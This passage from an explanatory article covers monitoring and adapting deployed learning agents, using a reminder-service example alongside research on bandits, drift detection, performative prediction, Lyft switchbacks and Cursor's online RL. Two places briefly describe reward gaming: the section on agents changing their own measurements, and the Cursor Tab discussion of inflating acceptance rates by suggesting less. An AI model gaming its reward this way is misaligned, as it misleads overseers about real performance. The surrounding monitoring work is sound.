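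The estimator can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most large errors above most small ones. Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, using predicted errors in place of true ones, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also trained models to predict incomes from US census data for one state and tested them on other states and years. In those tests, their method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false.

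The guarantee against false alarms holds only if cases with small errors don't receive high predicted errors more often after release than before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their data, but nobody can check it in a running service without outcomes. The estimator also uses only the inputs. If a link breaks while the recipients stay the same, the predicted errors don't change, and the monitor raises no alarm even though every reminder fails.

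A few true outcomes can fix this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small sample of known outcomes with predictions for everyone else. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average prediction for cases without outcomes + (average true result − average prediction) for cases with outcomes

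Suppose a model predicts 60% attendance among 950 people whose records are missing. The clinic phones 50 other people, chosen at random, to find out whether they attended. The model predicted 62% attendance for this group, but only 52% attended. Because the model was 10 points too high, the clinic lowers its estimate for the 950 from 60% to 50%. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The method also weights the predictions by how well they matched earlier outcomes.

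Zhang and colleagues tested this with one known outcome and 15 unknown ones at each step, and allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of runs.

| Task | Loss passes the limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with known outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Answering harder questions with a language model | Step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

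A monitor without any known outcomes raised no alarm during the image test. In the language model test, when a stronger model made the predictions, the alarm came at step 450 instead of about step 509. The predictions shortened the delay, but most of it remained, partly because this method, like the error estimator, tracks an average since launch.

The method needs new outcomes at every step from a random sample of current cases. It fails if the clinic hears only from people who answer the phone, because those people may also be more likely to attend. It also fails if the only known outcomes are from last month, because the correction then describes last month's errors. The reminder service gets nearly all its outcomes within a day, so it doesn't need either method for replies. If it starts to track attendance, it should phone a random sample every day and keep trying the people who don't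 answer.

### When the agent changes its own results

These methods were mostly designed for models that stay the same after release. A learning agent changes its policy to get different outcomes, so a monitor has to distinguish intended changes from faults.

Suppose everyone now gets the short message and the reply rate has risen to 60%. If a fault then lowers it to 50%, the service loses 100 replies a day, but a chart designed for a fall from 50% to 45% will stay close to zero. The chart needs a new normal rate after each policy change.

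A simple reset rule is to restart the chart whenever the policy changes and estimate the new normal rate from the first week's results. The rate from the original test is a poor substitute because messages often pass a test partly by luck. The reset rule has two weaknesses.

- Frequent resets leave too little data. If the agent changed its policy every day, the chart would restart after 1,000 sends and would usually miss falls of less than about 7.5 points.
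- Repeated resets can hide a slow decline. If each of ten policy changes lowers the reply rate by one point and the chart accepts each new rate as normal, the service loses ten points without an alarm.

Freezing the policy between reviews reduces the first problem. For the second, the service can keep another chart that it never resets, designed to detect a fall from the original 50% to 45%. The e-detector guarantee holds even if the rate changes, provided it stays at 50% or above, so policy changes that keep it there don't invalidate the chart.

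Neither chart shows whether the agent or the outside world caused a fall. The 50 people a day who still get the standard message can help show this by serving as a concurrent control group, if the service chooses them at random. If both groups reply less often, the cause is probably outside the agent, such as a holiday. If only the people who get the short message reply less often, the more likely cause is the message or how the agent uses it.

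The service can make this comparison with an e-detector too. Each day it pairs every person in the control group with a randomly chosen person who got the short message, and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one person replied. If the short message is at least as good, the reply comes from the control group in at most half of these pairs. A skeptic can therefore bet on the control group just as she bet on silence before. A holiday that affects both groups equally doesn't make this bet profitable.

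However, 50 pairs a day provide little evidence. If the short message's reply rate falls to 45% while the standard one's stays at 50%, a chart that averages one false alarm every 100 days needs about 3,400 pairs, or 68 days, to detect the change. With 500 pairs a day, detection would take about nine days, but a control group of 500 loses 50 replies a day while the short message is ten points better. The service should therefore use the overall reply rate to detect changes quickly, and the small control group to help explain alarms and detect lasting differences.

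### How many alarms to expect

Every additional monitor can produce false alarms. A monitor with an average run length of 100 days causes at most 0.3 false alarms a month on average. The table shows the effect of adding monitors, and what it would take to keep the total at 0.3 false alarms a month by raising the thresholds.

| Monitors | False alarms a month with a threshold of 100,000 | Threshold that keeps the total at 0.3 | Sends needed to detect a fall to 45% |
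|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.3 | 100,000 | 2,300 |
| 5 | up to 1.5 | 500,000 | 2,600 |
| 20 | up to 6 | 2 million | 2,900 |
| 100 | up to 30 | 10 million | 3,200 |

Raising the threshold adds little delay because the delay depends on the threshold's logarithm. Splitting the recipients into small groups adds much more. If the service had 20 groups of 50 recipients a day, a threshold of 100,000 for each group would keep the total at 0.3 false alarms a month. But each group would need 46 days to collect the 2,300 sends needed to detect a 5-point fall, compared with 2.3 days for the overall chart.

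The reminder service needs five statistical alarms. Two monitor the reply rate, one using a chart with a fixed normal rate and the other using a chart that restarts after policy changes. The other three monitor the control group, complaints and cancellations. If each alarm has an average run length of 100 days, together they cause at most 1.5 false alarms a month, which take about three hours of staff time. The actual number should be lower because CUSUM charts are conservative, so the service can keep the threshold of 100,000 for the reply rate. The checks on the exploration cap and the list of approved texts add no statistical false alarms, because they compare the agent's records with fixed rules.

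## When conditions change during learning

An alarm can show that replies have dropped, but the budget, the stopping rule and the agent's estimates are still based on records from before the drop. The people, rules or equipment described in those records may have changed since.

Behdin and colleagues sort the changes a deployed agent meets into four kinds, which would look like this in the reminder service.

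- The agent's own actions change the people it deals with, which the next section covers.
- The surroundings change for other reasons. Replies drop over a holiday, a phone network ages, or a mail program adds a filter.
- The goals change. If the owner starts to count kept appointments instead of replies, the reward is different even though recipients behave as before.
- Something new turns up that training never included, such as recipients whose phones summarise messages before anyone reads them. Some novelties are rare and very harmful, and an agent that has never met one may treat it as impossible.

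### Whether freezing the agent is safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing the policy in response to this has a drawback too, at least where the agent still receives a reward after release and cannot reach a perfect policy. A frozen policy gets worse as its surroundings change, until people notice and retrain it, and then the decline starts again.

In one experiment, an agent has to swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there while its joint rusts, which increases friction over 250,000 steps. One agent keeps learning, while another uses copies of the learner's policy, saved every 30,000 steps, and never updates them. The later copies do as well as the learner when there is no rust, but when the joint rusts, they lack the stronger pushes it needs and their performance drops. The pattern held across 30 runs.

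So freezing can cost reward. But exploration can't hurt a pendulum, and rust changes in only one direction, which makes it easy to follow.

The most serious objection to learning after deployment is that people can test a fixed policy thoroughly and list its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can still become unsafe when the world changes. That is true, but each update to a learning agent also makes earlier tests of that agent out of date. Both kinds of agent therefore need continued testing as the world changes. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy.

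Another objection is that the reward may be late, missing or wrong. A failing sensor or a broken reply counter can cause the agent to learn the wrong behavior. Behdin and colleagues accept this objection and limit their claim to rewards that people can trust.

Critics also say that periodic retraining is already a form of adaptation. Behdin and colleagues agree only if the agent itself decides when to retrain, because they don't want learning to wait for human judgement. Gazi and colleagues give people a larger part: the agent learns during a deployment, then people analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next one. They point out that health technology can change so much within a few years that the variables themselves are different. Someone then has to redesign the agent, because it can't learn from measurements it doesn't receive.

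The reminder service updates its policy twice a week, which is between the two positions. A complete freeze would be risky. Suppose a new filter lowered the standard message's reply rate to 40%, while the short message would still get 50%. A service that sent only the standard message would lose 100 replies a day and have no data showing that the short message would do better.

### Which safeguards stop working

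The stopping rule compared the short message with a known reply rate of 50%. Suppose a busy season raises the standard message's reply rate to 70% and the short message's to 60%. After 400 short messages, there would be about 240 replies, enough to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit. Reviewers would then adopt the short message and lose 100 replies a day until the season ends. Comparing the short message with standard messages sent on the same days, as described earlier, avoids this mistake.

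Old confidence intervals have a similar problem, because an interval from a test in April and May describes only April and May.

The exploration budget is partly safe from changing conditions. If the standard message has reply rate b, 20 complete failures lose 20b replies, which is 2% of the 1,000b that the standard message would have brought. The cap of 20 therefore respects the owner's percentage whatever b is. A higher cap lacks this guarantee because it depends on a floor estimated from old results, which may no longer hold.

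### Two equal messages that look different

Pooling results from different periods can make equally good messages appear to differ. Suppose reviewers allow a larger test of 7,000 reminders a week for two weeks. In the first week, both messages get a 50% reply rate, and the new one goes to 10% of recipients. In the second week, both get a 70% reply rate, and the new one goes to half of recipients.

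| | New message | Standard message |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 350 of 700 (50%) | 3,150 of 6,300 (50%) |
| Week 2 | 2,450 of 3,500 (70%) | 2,450 of 3,500 (70%) |
| Both weeks | 2,800 of 4,200 (66.7%) | 5,600 of 9,800 (57.1%) |

The new message looks almost ten points better because most of its recipients got it in the good week. An ordinary significance test gives a z-score of about 10.5, so reviewers would be convinced of a difference that doesn't exist. A confidence sequence calculated from the pooled rates would not help either, because the difference comes from timing rather than chance.

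*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case from marketing. An experimenter used Thompson sampling to compare messages A and B, and after day 8 the algorithm sent most of the traffic to A. On day 14 the experimenter tested the difference and found nothing significant, because B had received too little traffic. The daily figures then showed that B had done better on most days, even though the running averages had favoured A. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Because the running averages favoured A, the algorithm sent it more traffic, which left even less data on B to correct the mistake.

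The simplest fix is to compare the messages within each week and then average the differences, which are both zero here. Fiez and colleagues show that if the gap between the messages stays constant while both rates change, the most precise average weights each week by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who got each message that week. This gives the second week 74% of the weight.

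They also propose estimating the cumulative gain, which is the number of replies each message would have received if it had been sent to everyone. Using the importance weights described earlier, the estimate is 350/0.1 + 2,450/0.5 = 8,400 replies for the new message and 3,150/0.9 + 2,450/0.5 = 8,400 for the standard one. The estimate remains correct on average even if the gap between the messages changes, but small probabilities make it noisy.

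In several marketing experiments, daily reply rates had trends and cycles that followed no consistent pattern, but the differences in reply rates between messages were steadier. This is encouraging for comparing messages within the same period, though the experiments all came from one company.

Comparisons within a period only work if the shares stay constant during it. If the new message's share rises on the same Wednesday that the good season starts, the weekly figures mix two periods again. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) therefore keeps the allocation ratio constant within each block of patients. The reminder service already keeps the shares constant between reviews by freezing its policy, so each of these intervals can serve as a block.

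A test must also include each kind of day. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) describes an experiment in two halves with different conditions, where the aim is to find the best action on average. One version of UCB, although designed to allow for such differences, uses only the first action throughout the first half. It may then choose the wrong action because it never tried the second one under those conditions. More exploration on Saturday can't replace missing trials on Monday, so the service should send its 20 short messages every day of the week.

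### False positives in simulated trials

In *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017) measured how often this kind of error happens in simulated clinical trials that shift patients towards whichever treatment is doing better. All the treatments were equally good. Each trial had 200 patients in ten groups, and healthier patients became more common over time, which raised the average success rate from 45% to 58.5%. The tests were supposed to give a false positive 5% of the time.

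| Allocation rule | Two treatments | Three treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances throughout | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| A ratio chosen to limit failures without losing power | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| A form of Thompson sampling | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| A rule that nearly maximises successes (Gittins rule) | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| The Gittins rule with a protected control group | – | 4.8% |

The rules that most strongly favored the treatment with better results so far had the most false positives. If one treatment does better at first by luck, these rules assign it to more of the later patients, who would have done better than earlier patients on any treatment. This trend accounts for only part of the error, because Thompson sampling had a false positive rate of about 7% even without it.

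The review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) describes another of these simulations, with two treatments and 100 patients. False positives under the Gittins rule increased from 5% to almost 25% as the overall rise in the success rate went from zero to 24 percentage points.

Even small trends can be a serious concern in a busy service, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias from mixing periods. In the two-week example, a rise from 50% to 54% would push the z-score past 1.96 about half the time. Villar and colleagues conclude that only changes of more than about 25% in the outcome probability are a serious concern, which may be true of trials with only 100 or 200 patients.

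Such trends do occur. The BATTLE-1 lung cancer trial recruited patients for three years and enrolled more smokers towards the end. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* cites an older analysis that found moderate trends were common in a group of large cancer trials.

A randomisation test controls the false positives without a model of the trend. Researchers keep the observed outcomes in their original order, rerun the allocation rule many times as if the treatments were equal, and check how unusual the real difference is among the reruns. In the simulations, this kept false positives just under 5%, even with a rise of 24 points. But the test also lowered the chance of detecting a large real benefit under the Gittins rule, from 81% to 61% when there was no trend.

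Protecting the control group worked better when there were three treatments. The control group's share never fell below a third, the share it would get under equal allocation. In trials with one better treatment and no trend, this design detected the benefit 88% of the time, compared with 82% for equal allocation and 66% for the unprotected Gittins rule. However, it gave the best treatment to 55% of patients, compared with 76% under the unprotected rule. These results support using a large control group, but they don't show that a 5% group would make pooled averages safe, so the reminder service still has to make comparisons within periods.

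### Learning when total change is limited

The repairs so far address how people judge the results. The agent also has to choose messages while conditions change, and its regret then depends on how much those conditions change.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure this with a variation budget V. At each step, they take the largest change in any action's expected reward, and the sum of these changes must not exceed V. If reply rates fall by 5 percentage points every weekend and recover every Monday, the changes add up to 0.1 a week, or 5.2 a year. The measure includes changes that affect all messages equally, even though those don't alter which message is best.

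They compare the agent with one that always picks the best action at that moment. The lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve over T decisions with K actions is then of order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With constant reward rates it would be of order √T. The argument for the higher rate, leaving K aside, goes like this.

1. Divide the T decisions into batches of length Δ. At the start of each batch, nature picks one action at random and makes it better than the rest by 1/√Δ.
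2. A gap that small is too hard to detect reliably within Δ decisions. The agent loses about Δ × 1/√Δ = √Δ in each batch, or T/√Δ in total.
3. There are T/Δ batches, and each uses up about 1/√Δ of the variation budget. The shortest batches that V allows therefore have Δ = (T/V)^(2/3).
4. Putting this into T/√Δ gives V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Their method, Rexp3, comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It runs a standard learning algorithm for one batch, forgets everything and starts again. For a year of the reminder service with two messages, their formula gives these batch lengths:

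| Total change in a year | Days between restarts | Growth term of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | about 5,100 |
| 1 | 5.7 | about 6,400 |
| 5.2 | 1.9 | about 11,200 |

The growth terms leave out constants, but √T is only about 600. If reply rates keep changing at the same pace, V and the regret both grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per reminder never shrinks to zero.

In a simulation with two actions whose rates rose and fell in opposite directions, Rexp3's regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

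An agent also can't stop exploring if conditions keep changing. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that an agent whose regret grows only logarithmically under constant conditions can't do better than regret of order T/log T once abrupt changes are possible. Such an agent tries the worse action only about log T times, so it leaves gaps of roughly T/log T decisions between trials. If the worse action becomes the best one during a gap, the agent doesn't find out. For a year of reminders, T/log T is about 28,500, or four weeks of messages. An agent that explores on a fixed random share of decisions detects such changes through its later trials, which looked wasteful in the first section.

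### Windows, discounts and restarts

An agent can forget old results in three main ways. A restart discards everything at set times. A sliding window keeps only the most recent results. A discount reduces the weight of each result as it ages. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per reminder, a result from ten days ago counts 37% as much as a new one. Garivier and Moulines analysed the window and the discount for abrupt changes and found that both come close to the best possible rate. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that UCB with any of the three has regret of the best possible order under a variation budget.

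A window would have helped with the earlier message whose rate fell from 55% to 45% after 100 days. An average over the last seven days would have fallen to 50% in three and a half days, plus the one-day delay, instead of 100 days.

Choosing a window length is harder than choosing a method. Besbes and colleagues describe it as a choice between remembering and forgetting, since old results reduce noise but may no longer be true. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves a lower limit on the regret of sliding-window UCB that applies at every window length, so tuning the length cannot reduce regret below that limit.

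For the reminder service, a short calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a message's reply rate changes steadily by v a day and the service averages the last W days of 20 trials each. The average lags behind today's rate by vW/2, and its noise has a variance of 0.25/(20W). The expected squared error is

(vW/2)² + 0.25/(20W)

and it is smallest at W = (0.025/v²)^(1/3).

| Steady change in the reply rate | Best window | Typical error of the average |
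|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 61 days | 1.8 points |
| 1 point a week | 23 days | 2.9 points |
| 1 point a day | 6 days | 5.5 points |

When conditions change by a point a day, even the best window can't distinguish a good message from a slightly bad one, because the exploration cap of 20 trials a day produces too little recent data. Rexp3 avoids this problem by giving all actions equal chances at the start of each batch, but here that would mean sending 500 untried messages on the first day, when the cap allows 20. The service can discard old data as Rexp3 does, but it can't relearn as quickly.

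### When nobody knows how much will change

These formulas require V or v, which an owner rarely knows in advance. The agent can instead learn how much to remember. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) does this with BOB (bandit over bandit), in which one bandit algorithm chooses the window length for another. In a simulation where the amount of change was unknown, BOB had much lower regret than sliding-window UCB.

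A method called MASTER can be added to many learning algorithms, needs no advance knowledge of the change and provably reaches the best possible order of regret. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that MASTER's change detection is ineffective for runs of up to at least 1.24 billion steps, so over that span the method does little more than restart at random. The reminder service would need about 3,400 years to send that many reminders. In the paper's experiments, methods built on standard change detectors, like those in the previous section, detected the changes and did better than MASTER.

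The service should therefore rely on a detector and a fixed expiry date, and accept that the expiry date is partly a guess.

### What changes in the plan

The service should permanently keep sending the standard message to 50 people a day as a control group. It should choose them at random each day from all recipients, so that the group includes every kind of person and every day of the week. After 60 days, the service can estimate the reply rate from 3,000 control messages to within about 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to notice if the adopted message has become clearly worse. Checking the owner's tolerance of one point would take more than six months at this rate. The control group also provides the only current evidence of whether going back to the standard message would help, since that message may have stopped working too.

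Results should count as evidence for 60 days, which suits a change of about a point a month and is long enough for a full 50-day test. Results from before a detected change should stop counting at once. This applies to rejections as well as successes, so a message that failed in winter may be tested again in summer. The old records remain useful for learning about seasons, but they no longer justify a raised cap. After a detected change, the floor returns to zero, and the cap for any message still under test returns to 20.

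**Shorter intervals after a change.** More changes may follow the first, for example when a mail company introduces a filter in stages. If 5-point faults came every five days for a while, the square-root rule would give √(2 × 120 × 5/250), or about 2.2 days between reviews. The service should hold reviews on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays for two weeks after a detected change, which adds two hours of staff time a week.

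Fiez and colleagues note that failures of bandit algorithms often go unnoticed because nobody has set up a comparison to reveal them. To create one, the service can give the standard message two different labels and let the agent choose between them. Because the messages are identical, any difference the analysis finds is the method's fault. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to test with artificial changes before release. The service could run both tests in a simulation by adding a 20-point holiday effect to its old records.

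### What an abrupt change can still cost

Until outcomes from the new conditions arrive, the records look the same whether or not anything has changed, so any method must act the same way in both cases and may be wrong in one of them. If a message that everyone receives stops working at midnight, the day's delay in receiving outcomes is enough to lose 500 replies. Getting outcomes sooner or sending the message to fewer people at once would reduce this loss, but a better algorithm can't.

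A change can stay hidden for much longer where data are scarce. The chart for the whole service would detect a 10-point fall within a day's messages, but at 20 trials a day, detecting the same fall takes four weeks. If nobody receives a particular message any more, no monitor can show that it has become the best one. A 95% guarantee that assumes constant conditions does not account for the chance that they will change.

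## When the agent changes what it measures

Outside events such as a holiday or a new mail filter change reply rates. An agent's own actions can also change them, which Behdin and colleagues call action-induced non-stationarity. Comparing two messages within the same week controls for a holiday, but it can miss a change the agent caused, because the agent's earlier actions may have affected both groups of recipients.

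This happens in three ways.

- The agent changes people. Someone who has had many reminders may stop reading them.
- The agent changes something that people share. When a ride-hailing service sends a driver to the airport, nobody downtown can have that driver.
- The agent learns to raise the recorded reward without doing the task better, for instance by avoiding cases that could count against it.

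### Prompts that lose their effect

Habituation means that people respond less to something they have met many times. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in health apps, where a prompt tends to help at once but makes later prompts less effective or more of a burden. An agent that counts only the immediate reward may therefore send too many prompts.

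HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. In its first trial, 37 people used it for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 30% chance of sending each of them an activity suggestion. The VALENTINE study sent heart patients similar messages on a smartwatch for six months. University of Michigan's *Physical activity improves early with text messages in patients with heart problems* reports early gains that later diminished, and HealthDay's *Tailored Texts May Increase Physical Activity in Patients With CVD* gives the results by period. *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in University Students* describes a trial in which the effect also shrank.

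| Trial | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, next 30 minutes | 271 extra steps | 59 extra steps, averaged over the whole trial |
| VALENTINE, Fitbit users, next hour | 17% more steps (days 1–30) | None |
| VALENTINE, Apple Watch users, next hour | 10% more steps (days 1–30) | None on days 31–120, 6% more on days 121–182 |
| Students, daily total | 729 extra steps | Smaller |

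The effect doesn't always decline. Among Apple Watch users, the first gain was only a statistical trend, while the later one was significant. Even when the effect shrinks, the prompts may not be the cause, since the novelty of a new watch also wears off.

Two findings point more directly to the prompts. In the HeartSteps data, Liao and colleagues found that people who had recently received many suggestions seemed to respond less to the next one and to walk less afterwards. *Engagement in mHealth-Prompted Self-Measured Blood Pressure Monitoring* found higher engagement with weekly prompts than with daily ones, and offers habituation as a possible explanation.

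A short-term measure can also miss a benefit. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* found no short-term effect of notifications on people with high blood pressure. But participants used the app more after a notification, which may have contributed to the longer-term effects seen in the trial.

### A message that wins every weekly test

Suppose the reminder service has 7,000 recipients and each gets one reminder a week. Someone writes an urgent message, and the reviewers approve it for testing. At any moment, it gets 10 percentage points more replies than the standard message would get from the same people. But each urgent message makes its recipient 8 points less likely to reply to every later reminder. If everyone gets it, the reply rates look like this:

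| Week | Urgent message | Standard message, sent to people with the same history | Standard message, sent to people who never got the urgent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 34% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The urgent message outperforms the standard message by ten points every week. But over the four weeks it brings 13,440 replies, fewer than the 14,000 the standard message would have brought.

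The plan so far would not prevent this. If the service picks new people for its 20 trial messages each day, hardly anyone gets the urgent message twice during the test. After 20 days the service would have about 240 replies from 400 reminders. That is enough to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, so reviewers would adopt the urgent message.

The alarm on the overall reply rate would go off in the third week. Reviewers would look at the control group, which the service draws again each day from all recipients. Those people have had urgent messages in earlier weeks, so their reply rate has fallen too, and the reviewers would probably blame something outside the agent. If they returned to the standard message in the fourth week anyway, the rate would drop to 26%, and the fallback would look like a mistake even though it would stop further damage.

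The service can avoid this by keeping the same people in each group. It should send the 20 trial messages a day to the same 140 people, who then get the new message every week. In the example, the fourth planned test would find about 328 replies from 800 reminders, well below the 365 at which Pocock's boundary stops a test for harm. (Replies from the same person are not independent, so the boundaries become approximate.)

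A fixed test group also limits lasting damage. If all 140 people stopped replying for good, the service would lose 10 replies a day, which is the owner's limit. A 50-day test with new people picked each day would reach almost 1,000 people, and if they all stopped replying, the service would lose more than 60 replies a day.

The control group should likewise be 350 people, chosen at random once, who get only the standard message. This fixed group replaces the daily draw in the earlier plan, but still gets 50 messages a day and covers every day of the week. In the fourth week, its reply rate would be 50%, compared with 36% for everyone else, a gap of about five standard errors. A fixed group also fits the owner's limit better, because the limit is based on the replies the standard message would have brought if the service had never used another.

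### Putting the later cost into the reward

Designers can also make the agent take later effects into account. The second version of HeartSteps keeps a "dosage" score for each user. Five times a day, it multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last update. The score approaches 20 if the user gets a suggestion every time, and falls by about 23% a day if they get none. The agent uses this score to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce later activity, and is less likely to send one when the estimated reduction is larger.

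*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) takes a simpler approach for Oralytics, an app that encourages people to look after their teeth. It adds a penalty to the reward to represent the delayed harm of sending messages, so the agent can remain an ordinary bandit algorithm, which is stable and easy to run. The designers have to choose the form of the penalty before the trial, using expert knowledge and simulations, because they can't easily change the algorithm once it starts.

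In the reminder example, the first urgent message gains 0.10 of a reply and loses 0.08 at each of the next three reminders, so its net value is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14. The values for the following weeks are −0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, which brings the total to −0.08 per person, or 560 lost replies among 7,000 people. The last two messages seem worthwhile only because the calculation ends after a month. If the reminders continue, those messages do harm too, and a cost term that covers only the first month misses it.

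### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A model that was accurate on old data may then be wrong about data collected after it is put to use.

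The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, which changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining then returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared prediction errors, γ/β is 1.

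Suppose the reminder service predicts next month's reply rate and sends more reminders when it expects more replies. Extra reminders tire people, and the actual rate is 80% minus 0.6 times the prediction. If the service starts with a prediction of 70% and retrains each month, its predictions go from 70% to 38%, 57%, 46% and 53%, eventually settling at 50%. If people react twice as strongly, so that the rate is 110% minus 1.2 times the prediction, the stable prediction is still 50%. But if the service starts at 55%, it then predicts 44%, 57%, 41% and 60%, moving further from 50% each time.

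With limited data, the guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and the model only gets close to the stable point. Even the milder reaction in the example, with an ε of 0.6, is outside that range. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if the loss doesn't meet the conditions on its shape or if the data react too strongly.

A stable model can still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under a further condition on the loss, stable models lie close to the best possible model when ε is small. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. Reviewers therefore can't treat an agent's policy as better because it has stopped changing. For example, an agent that compared the two messages every week would choose the urgent one every time, but that wouldn't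 show that the urgent message was better.

The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. That isn't true when people habituate to a message and respond to it differently in the fourth week than in the first.

### Driver matching at Lyft

In a ride-hailing service, the agent's choices affect people it isn't currently dealing with. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the agent that Lyft uses to match riders and drivers. Every few seconds, it assigns available drivers to waiting riders. It continually estimates how much an available driver can expect to earn in the coming hours at each place and time, and uses this to judge a trip:

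value of a trip = fare + expected earnings at the destination − expected earnings at the start

Suppose a driver can expect to earn $225 from the current location. A $20 trip to a place where drivers can expect $190 is worth −$15 (20 + 190 − 225), while a $15 trip to a place where they can expect $230 is worth $20 (15 + 230 − 225). The agent therefore prefers the cheaper trip. The full formula also allows for cancellations and gives later earnings less weight. Each match moves a driver, which changes the supply of drivers available to later riders.

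This makes an ordinary split test misleading. Suppose 10% of ride requests find no driver, and a new algorithm would reduce this to 8% if Lyft used it for everyone. If it handles only half of the riders, it still spreads drivers better across the city, which also helps the other half. Both groups might have a rate of 9%, and the test would show no difference. Conversely, an algorithm that merely takes drivers from the other group could show 8% against 12%, even though using it for everyone would leave the rate at 10%.

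Lyft used a switchback experiment instead, in which everyone in a region gets the same algorithm and the region alternates between the two over time. In the paper's simplified example with one-hour periods, a random draw for each consecutive pair of hours decides which algorithm runs first, and the other runs second. The algorithms swap hours in the second week, so each runs once in every hour of the week. Lyft made separate draws for each region.

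When the algorithm changes, the drivers are still where the previous one sent them. This effect of an earlier period on a later one is called carry-over. Lyft's new algorithm could move drivers only by giving them riders who were going the right way, and most measures took two to three hours to settle. Lyft discarded the data around each switch and concluded that it needed periods of more than four hours. If a region switches after every period and the first three hours don't count, a week looks like this:

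| Length of a period | Periods a week | Usable hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 42 | 42 |
| 6 hours | 28 | 84 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 126 |
| 24 hours | 7 | 147 |

Longer periods leave more usable hours but fewer independent comparisons, so one unusual day can distort the result more easily. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this trade-off central to designing such experiments. It treats period lengths as random and lets the chance of a switch depend on how long the current algorithm has been running.

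Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how much discarding data helps when carry-over fades at a steady rate. To halve the error, a standard switchback must run eight times as long. With well-chosen discard periods, it must run only about four times as long, apart from a logarithmic factor.

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) warns that if carry-over lasts about as long as the experiment, the estimate is usually too noisy to be useful. For the reminder service, if tiredness takes four weeks to fade, each period would need to last perhaps eight weeks, which allows only about six a year. Fixed groups of people suit this service better, because its effects last for weeks but mostly stay with the person who got the message. Switchbacks suit Lyft, where the effects spread to other people but fade within hours.

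Lyft ran the experiment in all its cities. Azagirre and colleagues report that the share of requests without an available driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. They estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. These are the company's own results. The revenue figure comes from its internal models, and the results table gives no margins of error.

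### Learning from users at Cursor

Cursor makes programming tools and trains two of them on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the reward for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25 and showing nothing gets 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being accepted is above 25%. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data from it.

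Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. An agent with this reward could raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, so the number of accepted suggestions matters too. If users had previously accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. On these figures, the model mostly left out suggestions that users would have rejected.

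Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can edit files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning cycle that takes about five hours.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
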